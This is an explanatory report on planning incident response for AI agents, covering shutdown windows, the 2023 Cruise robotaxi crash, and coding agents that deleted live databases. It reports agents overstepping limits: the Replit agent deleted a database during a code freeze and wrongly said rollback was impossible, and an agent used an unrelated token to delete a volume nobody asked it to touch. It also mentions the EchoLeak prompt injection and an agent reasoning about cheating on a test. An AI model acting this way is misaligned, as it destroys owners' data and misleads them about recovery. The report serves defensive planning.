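# Incident response planning for autonomous AI agents that cause harm

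## What a response plan for an AI agent must decide

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment account, to take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and place orders, and some of those actions go wrong. Incident response is the organised work of detecting a harmful event, stopping it, repairing the damage and learning from what happened. Computer security teams have done this for decades, mostly against human intruders and malicious software.

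*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent incident as any event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a user's machine changed the system in ways nobody had intended and left the computer unusable. The agent had permission to be there, and no intruder was involved. A plan for such events has to settle in advance who may stop an agent, by what means, and how soon. The timing is probably the hardest to decide, since software acts quickly and some of its effects are permanent.

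### The standard stages

The standard reference is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third and current revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, sorts the work into six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous, and cover policy and authority, knowledge of the organisation's risks, and safeguards such as backups and logs. Detect, Respond and Recover make up incident response proper, in which staff find and analyse possible incidents, act on them, and restore whatever the incidents damaged. Lessons feed back into all six Functions as soon as people learn them.

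Many plans still follow an older four-stage cycle, which NIST published in 2012: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) maps its steps on to that cycle. (Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.) This is not a serious problem, since Nelson and colleagues provide a table that converts the old stages into the new Functions and let organisations use whichever model suits them. The old vocabulary also separates three jobs that matter a great deal with agents. Containment keeps the harm from growing before anyone has removed its cause. Eradication removes the cause and any way back in, and recovery returns systems to normal operation.

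NIST changed the model because incidents had become broader and slower to recover from. In 2012, most were narrow in scope, and teams usually finished handling them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Agents also add a shorter timescale, because the harm itself may take only minutes.

It is less clear whether the guidance covers agents at all. It defines an incident as a threat to information or systems "without lawful authority", or a breach of law or policy. An agent that pays out too much money through an account its owner gave it may not clearly meet either condition. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separate attacks on AI systems from harm caused by AI misuse or malfunction. They list recommendations on the second as work that NIST planned to start. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity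 incidents*, slides of the same date, Nelson (2026) was still asking which example incidents called for new guidance. Until that guidance exists, planners can borrow the stages from cybersecurity but have to work out much of the rest themselves, especially the timing.

### Putting events in order

Planning for each of those stages involves ordering the events, marking the points of no return, and setting the shutdown windows. For example, a hypothetical online shop lets an agent pay refunds. At 18:00 an engineer shortens the time the agent waits for the payment company to respond. During the night the payment company responds slowly. The agent treats silence as failure and sends the request again, so some customers get their money twice. At 02:10 an alert fires because the night's refund total looks too high.

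The engineer on call learns of these events in almost reverse order. The engineer sees the alert first, then the double payments, and learns only the next morning about the change at 18:00 and that the doubling began at 01:50. Investigators need the order of events to explain the harm and its extent, and the order of discovery to judge what anyone could reasonably have decided at 02:15. If they confuse the two, they may blame the engineer for ignoring facts that nobody had yet, or overlook a warning that was in a log for twenty minutes.

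Each timeline entry needs the time of the event and the time of its discovery. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' vulnerabilities to attack, recommends an auditable timeline and a decision log. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to record their own actions too, and to protect the integrity of those records.

Investigators work from a log of tool calls, the requests by which an agent uses other programs. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record every attempted call, what the tool returned, the tool's state before, during and after the call, and how the agent got access to the tool. They also want timestamps and identifiers for the user, the session and the component that acted. The component identifier matters because several programs may share one account. If the refund agent shares its account with a nightly bookkeeping program, investigators cannot tell from the payment record alone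 which of them made the payment.

A single log is rarely enough. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that the organisation running an agent and the provider of a tool can record different things. In the shop, the agent's log shows one failed request and one successful one, while the payment company's log shows two payments. An investigator can see the fault only by comparing the logs and checking that the two clocks agree. Matching logs gets harder when several agents are involved. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracing, which gives each action an identifier that links it to the whole chain of work across agents and tools. The paper's minimum record contains the prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction.

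Responders cannot replace a missing log by running the agent again because, as Meghnagi and colleagues point out, the same prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. Logs also expire. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if it had detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored by default. An incident discovered after two months may therefore be impossible to reconstruct.

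A model's written reasoning is good evidence of where to look, but its tool calls are a better record of what happened and when. Chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, can reveal problems early. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained its strategy for cheating on a test. They also warn that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

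Missing records limited what Ezell and colleagues could learn from a real case, EchoLeak. Researchers reported this flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025: an email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Working from public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults may well need different repairs.

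### Points of no return and the time that remains

A point of no return is the event after which stopping the agent no longer prevents a given harm and nobody can undo that harm. Suppose the payment company holds the shop's refunds until 02:40 and then pays them all out irreversibly. If the agent requests a refund at 02:00, stopping the agent afterward won't prevent the payment, but the shop can still cancel the refund until 02:40, so the point of no return is the payout.

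The first actionable signal is the earliest evidence that would have justified intervening, whether or not anyone acted on it. The time between that signal and a point of no return is the shutdown window. A response prevents the harm only if its four steps fit inside the window:

*detection + triage + decision + execution < shutdown window*

Detection runs from the signal until a person or a program notices it. In triage, responders check that the alarm is real and judge how urgent it is. Then someone with authority decides what to do, and execution lasts until the measure has taken effect. The total response time is the sum of these four stages, though NIST's guidance contains no such formula. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to set their pace by the incident's scope, its likely impact, how time-critical it is and the resources available.

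The first sign of trouble that night is the alert at 02:10, which leaves the responders 30 minutes to act. Suppose they need 25 of them: ten to confirm the double payments, five to reach a manager authorized to halt refunds, and ten to stop the agent and have the payment company hold the batch. They finish at 02:35, with five minutes left. The next morning, the shop learns that the payment company's log had shown two refunds for one order since 01:50. That is never right, so the log entry was enough to justify intervening. The responders could have had 50 minutes, but detection took 20 of them, so the shop should look for more time there.

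A five-minute margin is thin. If the manager takes eleven minutes to answer the phone instead of five, the stop comes at 02:41, which is too late. The relevant figure for planning is the response time on a slow night, not the average from daytime drills. General targets can also mislead. Microsoft's advice on AI incidents sets a target of reducing active harm within the first hour, which would miss the shop's deadline by half an hour.

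One incident can cause several harms that become irreversible at different times. The agent's confirmation emails can't be recalled once sent, so that harm can only be prevented. If the payment company pays out again at 08:40, a team that misses the first deadline still has six hours to protect the second batch. It is therefore better for a planner to list each harm separately with its own deadline than to look for a single deadline for the whole incident.

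If the four steps take longer than the window allows, the organisation has to shorten the steps or extend the window. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write into policy which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, which saves time on the decision. They also suggest letting security software carry out some containment automatically, and authorising outside firms such as cloud providers to do the same. Automation can save nearly all the time that people would need, which is why nuclear reactors and stock exchanges rely on automatic stops. The shop can also move the point of no return. If the payment company holds refunds until mid-morning, there is more time for every step, but some customers will lose patience.

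A response plan should call for stopping the agent before diagnosing what went wrong. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and holds that every system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. Microsoft also puts containment first, with the investigation running alongside, and judges that a late escalation can do far more harm than a needless one. Security teams sometimes delay containment, and may steer an intruder into a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no connection to other systems, to watch what happens there. Nelson and colleagues caution that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access in the meantime. Watching an agent also uses up the time available to stop it.

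### From slowing an agent to ending every copy

Operators can intervene without shutting the whole agent down. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is interruptibility, which means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls for doing so. Developers should therefore build these controls outside the agent's own reasoning process and offer several levels of intervention, from slowing the agent to pausing, isolating and finally terminating it.

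In *SoK*, responders isolate an agent by simultaneously revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queues of waiting work and saving a snapshot of its sandbox. A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system. Rotating a credential means replacing it so the old one stops working. In the shop, the grades would look roughly like this.

| Stop | Effect on the refund agent | What remains |
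|---|---|---|
| Slow it | A few refunds a minute at most | Wrong refunds, though fewer |
| Pause it | No new refunds | Requests already with the payment company |
| Withdraw one permission | It answers customers but cannot pay | The same requests, and any other route to the account |
| Isolate it | No working credentials, no outside traffic, frozen queues | The process and its memory, for investigators to examine |
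| End one copy | That copy stops | Other copies and scheduled jobs |
| End every copy | The refund service stops | Payments already made, and keys, files or jobs elsewhere |

A narrow stop makes the decision easier. Meghnagi and colleagues describe the ability to withdraw an agent's access to a single outside service within minutes as the difference between surgical containment and an outage. The manager who hesitates at 02:20 to close the whole refund service may readily agree to take away the agent's power to pay. But a narrow stop works only if responders have guessed the cause correctly. If the agent can reach the money by another route, they will have lost time removing the wrong permission. The first stop should therefore be wider when responders understand less about the cause.

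A response plan must also decide who carries out the stop. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that builds incident response into the agent's loop. After each step, the system checks a set of rules. If one matches, the agent performs the containment and recovery that the rule prescribes, then derives a new rule to catch similar plans in later tasks. This should make detection and decision take very little time. But because the check comes after the step, it can't prevent a single irreversible action. The agent also carries out its own correction, which is hard to reconcile with the interruptibility principle. The design suits an ordinary fault like the doubled refunds better than an agent that an attacker has taken over.

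### Why stopping does not reverse

Even the widest stop prevents only the agent's future actions. Other systems will still carry out the requests it has already sent. If the engineer stops the refund agent at 02:20 and does nothing else, the payment company still pays the doubled refunds at 02:40. The ten minutes for execution therefore had to include a call to the payment company.

An agent may also leave behind keys, accounts, files or running jobs that still work after responders have stopped it. For example, it may have made a key for a second program or scheduled a job for the morning. Ending the process first can make these harder to find, because the contents of its working memory may be lost. Responders can save a snapshot before ending the process, but a snapshot that takes ten minutes is too slow if they have only five minutes to prevent the harm. The plan should specify in advance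 which harms justify losing the evidence.

Repair also has layers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, treats blocking an event, repairing an object and repairing its descendants as different outcomes. In the shop, holding a refund blocks an event, and correcting a customer's balance repairs an object. The descendants are anything other programs have since calculated from the wrong balance, such as a tax report or a credit limit. According to the survey, anyone who claims a broader recovery must identify the affected descendants, test whether the bad influence has gone from them, and disclose what still can't be inspected or controlled. A high rate of blocked actions is not evidence that any of this has been done.

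Harm in software spreads mainly through shared systems, copies of the agent, and stolen credentials. One wrong entry in a shared database affects every program that reads it. The same agent can run on many machines, and anyone who holds its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a checkpoint (a saved copy of them) can start it where its first owner cannot shut it down. A key stolen from one system opens others that the agent was never supposed to access. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that searches only superficially beyond the known targets may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere indefinitely. Each new place has its own point of no return and often a different owner, who can respond only after noticing the harm or being told of it.

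## A physical incident for comparison, the Cruise robotaxi collision of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and then a robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It had no passengers or human driver, and no one was monitoring it continuously from a remote location, so its response in the first few seconds depended entirely on its software.

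Few incidents have left such detailed public records. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. It filed both reports with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the two reports' timelines and advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the most favourable light. That caution probably matters more for the reports' account of what Cruise's staff intended than for the speeds the car recorded.

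### The collision, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were crossing an intersection side by side. The pedestrian had stepped into the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. As she crossed its lane, the robotaxi sped up from roughly 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

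The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and carried her on its hood and roof. She fell into the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The robotaxi sent its first braking command half a second after she fell and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after the more serious kinds of collision and to pull over out of traffic after others. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with lasers, could detect little more than one raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car, classed the impact as a side collision and started to pull over. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed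 to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

The car reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath and never identified that she was there. It stopped because one wheel was slipping against her legs, and the mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a fault mode 5.8 seconds after the impact. It came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Without that fault, it could have driven as far as 100 feet.

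Each injury had its own point after which it could no longer be prevented. The table uses Exponent's timings, counted from the robotaxi's impact, but which event should count as the first actionable signal is a matter of judgement.

| Injury | First actionable signal | Point of no return | Shutdown window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact by the Nissan | Predicted paths of car and pedestrian cross, −4.8 s | The Nissan hits her, −2.9 s at the latest | None for Cruise, which could not stop the Nissan |
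| Impact by the robotaxi | The Nissan hits her, −2.9 s | Last braking command that avoids contact, −0.78 s | 2.1 s |
| Dragging | The robotaxi detects a collision, 0 s | The pullover begins, 1.83 s | 1.8 s |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the first collision. It also thought a human driver would probably have done no better, since people need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman answers that the car physically had enough time to stop, and that it had reason enough to brake because it had tracked the pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away. Koopman's argument seems stronger, since by Exponent's own figures the software had about two seconds, which is a long time for a computer. If the software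 had waited for her to land in the lane, however, it would have had almost no time.

At a lower speed, the car could have braked later and still stopped in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

### Whether a remote operator could have acted in time

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona who connected to a car when it reported trouble. According to Koopman, they connected within five seconds of the impact, apparently with slightly delayed video, while the car was already pulling over. Luu's notes on the investigation, *cruise report*, include a conflicting message in which Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before the remote staff connected. Koopman's version fits better with Cruise's interview notes, in which one operator recalled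 that the car "was already pulling over to the side". But Quinn Emanuel could not question that operator, so the timing remains unsettled.

In either version, nobody in Arizona could have prevented the dragging from starting. Someone who connected at exactly five seconds would have had 0.8 seconds before the car's own fault mode began to slow it. If the wheel had not slipped, the car would have taken about seven seconds to travel the other 80 feet at its top speed. A remote operator with a working stop control might then have stopped the car sooner, but only if they had understood the delayed images almost at once.

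A more promising approach is to change what the car does while it waits for a person. Koopman recommends that after detecting a collision, a car stay where it is until remote staff have looked at the scene. A stationary car cannot drag anyone, so triage can take a minute instead of a second. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early, and that one of them could have prevented the dragging.

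After the car stopped, the pedestrian was still trapped underneath and needed rescue and medical care. A bystander's call reached emergency dispatchers at 9:31 p.m. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted the dispatchers. Firefighters freed her with heavy rescue tools at 9:40, according to the timeline in Luu. Meanwhile, emergency crews told the remote staff several times to keep the car where it was. A plan for such an event therefore has to include a call to people who can physically help, without relying on a passer-by to make it.

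### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

The remote staff may have known about the dragging within seconds, but the people running Cruise's response took more than six hours to find out. At 9:49 p.m. the company's incident team labelled the event a minor collision. By about 10:17 contractors had reached the scene, and one noted blood and skin on the road behind the car. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer who had reviewed the remote centre's data told colleagues that the car had driven on, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. A full video had been available since 2:14, but Cruise's system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after processing everything else from the car.

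Cruise had a written response plan for major incidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". Roughly 200 people joined and left an online war room, where they quickly turned their attention to news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. The fire department had no first-hand knowledge of the Nissan, which Cruise could have told it about. Firefighters had seen the injured woman under the car and could have told Cruise, which did not know this.

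By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Before noon, Cruise's representatives met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the cars. They planned to play the full video and answer questions. The internet connection faltered in both meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. The DMV received it ten days later and said it had learned of the car's second movement from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA until the third, in early November.

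Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and coordination, and did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. That is plausible, since Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to the city's police and fire departments the same day. But several employees described colleagues as relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Cruise's statements to the press are harder to excuse. Its communications staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, hours after senior members of the team knew this was false.

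On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. Its order cited both the car's behaviour and the missing information. An accurate account on the first day would have let regulators judge the danger three weeks earlier, though it might not have prevented the suspension.

### One street, 950 driving systems

The movement that injured the victim ended after 8.8 seconds, and once the car had stopped, it could not hurt anyone else. The emergency crews had an address and a victim they could see. Responders to a software incident often have none of these advantages, because the harm may already have spread to other systems.

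According to NHTSA (2023), Cruise's recall covered 950 units of its driving system, whose collision detection software could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash. Any of these cars might also have dragged a person lying low in front of it. Cruise therefore also had to prevent another dragging, without knowing when or where it would become too late to stop it.

Cruise's safety and engineering teams recognised this. At a meeting shortly after noon on 3 October, they asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it. Vogt called the collision extremely rare, with some justification, since it was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving. But rarity would not make the next such collision less serious, and Cruise had no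 fix ready. It would have been safer to halt the cars, or at least to stop them from pulling over after any collision.

The suspension three weeks later applied only to California, but Cruise also had driverless cars in other states. By 27 October Cruise had decided to pause driverless operations everywhere, and it told NHTSA that no new incident on the road had prompted the decision. The delay therefore seems to have caused no second injury of this kind, but only because the same conditions did not recur.

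In early November Cruise reported the recall and a software update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. All its cars had the same fault because they shared software, which also meant that Cruise could fix them all with one update sent over the air. The same is true of an AI agent that a company runs in many copies, provided the company can still reach every copy.

Cruise no longer operates its robotaxi service. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff in December 2023, as Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A year later, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

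### When stopping is the hazard

Cruise had reasons to want its cars out of the way after a collision, because its robotaxis had repeatedly stalled in traffic and obstructed emergency crews. In August 2023, a long line of them stopped in San Francisco's North Beach. Koopman suggests that public criticism of these stoppages may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so readily. The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that the standard that defines the term does not require the remaining risk to be minimal in any objective sense.

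Sudden braking can also cause a rear-end collision. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) is a recall notice for 1,194 Cruise vehicles that might brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

The problem continued after Cruise shut down. In December 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, a former competitor, stalled in San Francisco's streets during a power outage. A stopped car won't run into anyone, but it can block other drivers and fire engines. Waiting for remote staff also works less well in a citywide emergency, because many cars may need help at once and each one stays in the road until somebody responds.

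A response plan for vehicles therefore needs more than one safe state. A car that has hit nothing should usually clear the junction, while a car that may have hit a person should stay still until someone has checked underneath it. The Cruise robotaxi was capable of both responses, but it moved when it should have stayed still because it had located the pedestrian incorrectly. A car that cannot tell what it has hit or where the person is should stay still, because blocking a lane is a smaller risk than moving.

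## Coding agents that deleted live databases

Coding agents, which write and run software for developers, have deleted several live databases since 2025. Deleted data, unlike a crash injury, may be recoverable, but its owner may not know whether it is for hours or days. This uncertainty affects the response, because people act differently when they think their data is gone for good. In two well-documented cases, the owners at first wrongly believed they had permanently lost data.

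### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025 an AI coding agent on Replit deleted a live production database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. Replit's agent writes software from a user's descriptions. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to an article from The Register in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025). He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). A code freeze, which barred any changes to the software, was in force at the time.

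The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version, because it had destroyed them all. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. LatestLY quotes his post about this, which is dated 18 July, the same day as his post about the deletion, so the false belief probably lasted hours rather than days. Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself.

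Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Either way, a responder would need to check the answer before relying on it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. The guide referred to the "development environment", so a reader might have doubted that it covered live data, but it was reason enough to try a rollback.

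The deletion was therefore reversible, although Lemkin had been told it was not. A team that wrongly believes its data is gone may make the loss permanent by rebuilding on the same system and overwriting what was left, or by closing the account that holds the old versions. A team that wrongly assumes it has a good backup may lose just as much by taking its time while the last real copy expires. In both cases, responders should stop all writing to the damaged system, ask whoever runs the storage what copies exist, and test a restoration on a separate machine. The agent's opinion can suggest where to look, but responders should not stop looking because of it.

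Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and improved its rollback system. It also worked on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live software.

### PocketOS, nine seconds and two days

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the company lost its live database on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, the company's test environment, when a credential failed to match. Cursor found a working token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, or virtual disk,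 that held the database at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and another employee in public messages on X. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored the old copy and spent Saturday helping its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

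Railway did have the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps additional copies off-site in case of disasters. The deletion had spread to the records of the backups, so the backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface even though they still existed. Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", but shows his post with Monday's date.

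Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Cooper agree the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. This seems to conflict with Crane's article, which quotes a reply from Cooper to the early messages. The most likely explanation is that the recovery started only after they spoke directly, despite the earlier public exchange on X. If so, nearly all of the two days was spent finding out that recovery was possible and reaching someone who could do it. A customer can prepare by asking its provider in advance which copies of its data exist and whom to call on a Friday evening.

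The recovery also came too late to prevent one of the harms. On Saturday morning, less than a day after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. The deletion was reversible for days, and the database was restored on Sunday, but the rental companies had needed it by opening time on Saturday.

### Lost files in July and September 2026

In July 2026, several users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data while working as a coding agent. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. Three days later, according to the AI Incident Database (2026), the developer Bruno Lemos reported that the model had wiped a live database. A third user, Kudish, recovered data from backups.

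Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about the deleted files. The company had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that most involved users who had given Codex, its coding agent, full access to their computers without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to make the name of the user's home folder point to a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. This fits Shumer's loss, since he acknowledged using full access. It does not explain the loss of Lemos's tables, which were cleared by "destructive integration tests" according to his screenshot. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that OpenAI later changed Codex to check the target of a deletion first. That change would probably not have helped Lemos.

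OpenAI had already noted in its safety report for GPT-5.6 that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because so many people use the model that even rare overreach could destroy some users' important files.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a slower deletion in September, though the account rests on a Reddit post that its writer has since removed. A developer had asked a Claude agent to work only on copies of his files. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. The agent's clean-up of the folder followed these links and deleted about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds, when it should have deleted only 7,300. It also destroyed the stored history he could have used to restore the rest, and he had no copy elsewhere.

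### Why the safeguard must come before the deletion

Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, which is quick by the standards of most companies, but the window for intervening was nine seconds. In that time, even someone watching the screen would have had to notice that the agent had opened the wrong file, understand why that mattered and stop it. Stopping the agent after Railway had accepted the request would not have helped, because a single command deleted the whole volume.

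The September deletion went file by file, so stopping it halfway would have saved many files. No person can reliably read an alert and act on it in 50 seconds, but a simple automatic limit could have stopped the agent in time. If the system had halted the agent after 8,000 deletions, slightly more than the job required, at least 40,000 live files would have survived. A limit on the number of deletions can't stop a single command that erases everything, so other safeguards have to act before such a command takes effect.

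**Approval.** A person can confirm a destructive action before it runs, or review an agent's code before it takes effect. Crane wants a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. He is right that the check must be outside the agent's control, because the written rules in his project and Lemkin's instructions both failed to prevent a deletion. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex always needs approval to call an outside tool if the tool's maker has marked the call as destructive. This safeguard depends on the marking, and a command sent straight to a hosting company with a token from a forgotten file may have none. People who must approve hundreds of harmless actions a day also stop reading them, so it is better to require approval only for the few that nobody can undo.

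**Delayed deletion.** Delaying permanent deletion gives people more time to respond. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to requests from programs, a change listed in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). If that rule had applied a week earlier, Crane could have undone the deletion when he noticed it. A 48-hour delay can still be too short for a business that closes at weekends, because if an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, the deletion can no longer be undone by Monday.

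A backup should be stored where the agent's credentials cannot reach it. It should also be recent, because restoring even a perfect copy from three months ago loses three months of bookings. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that later in July, Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

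The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the volume with a token that could only manage web addresses. Crane complains that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that some tokens are limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. His reply only partly answers Crane, who also wanted to limit what a program may do within a workspace or project. Abdelwahab also claims that an agent using Railway's own set of predefined tools cannot go rogue. That seems too strong, because an agent that can run commands on a developer's machine can bypass those tools, as this one did.

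If a company can adopt only one of these measures at first, delayed deletion is probably the best choice. It protects against faults that nobody predicted, including faults in other safeguards, and costs little beyond two days of storage. Narrow permissions should come next.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

The planner has to classify the agent's actions by whether they can be reversed before the agent starts, because nobody has time to work this out during an incident. Three classes are enough for most purposes.

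| Class | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a setting that Railway holds as a draft until someone deploys it | Go ahead, and log the change |
| Reversible for a limited time | Deleting a volume that the owner can restore for 48 hours | Go ahead only if an alert with the deadline reaches a person at once |
| Irreversible | Emailing customers, or deleting data along with its only backup | Wait for a person's approval |

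The same action can belong to different classes depending on how it is done. Until Railway changed its rule in late April 2026, deleting a volume belonged in the second row if a person did it on the website and, as far as a customer could tell, in the third if a program did it. Planners should therefore class each action by the most dangerous way the agent could perform it.

Two actions can also do more harm together than either does alone. On the image-recognition platform Roboflow, deleted projects stay in a trash folder for 30 days, but users can empty the folder immediately, according to Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. An agent with permission to both delete projects and empty the trash can delete projects permanently, and the planner should class it accordingly.

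Teams should treat an undo function that nobody has tested as less reliable than its documentation suggests. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a post on Railway's help forum, describes a customer who deleted the wrong volume and tried to recover it within the grace period. Railway's system listed the volume as ready and attached to a service, but also as due for deletion on 23 July, and the customer couldn't open it. The volume held only development data. A team should restore something unimportant once before relying on the same steps for data it needs.

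Finally, an action's class should depend on the harm it causes as well as on whether the data can be recovered. PocketOS got its bookings back, but by then its customers had lost a Saturday. If a business can't operate without a database, deleting it becomes irreversible in practice after a few hours, even if the storage company promises to restore it. When a planner can't tell which class an action belongs to, the safest choice is to treat it as irreversible.

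### Compensating actions

A compensating action offsets a completed step that cannot be erased. For example, a bank that has paid the wrong person arranges a second payment in the other direction and keeps both on record. PocketOS did something similar on the Saturday when it rebuilt bookings from payment records. This did not restore the database, but it let PocketOS's customers serve some of the people at the counter.

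*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), by Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, describes a typical case in which an agent posts a file of sensitive employee data in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can still open the file, posts it in the right channel and notifies those affected of the mistake. These steps limit the harm well, but they can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read the file.

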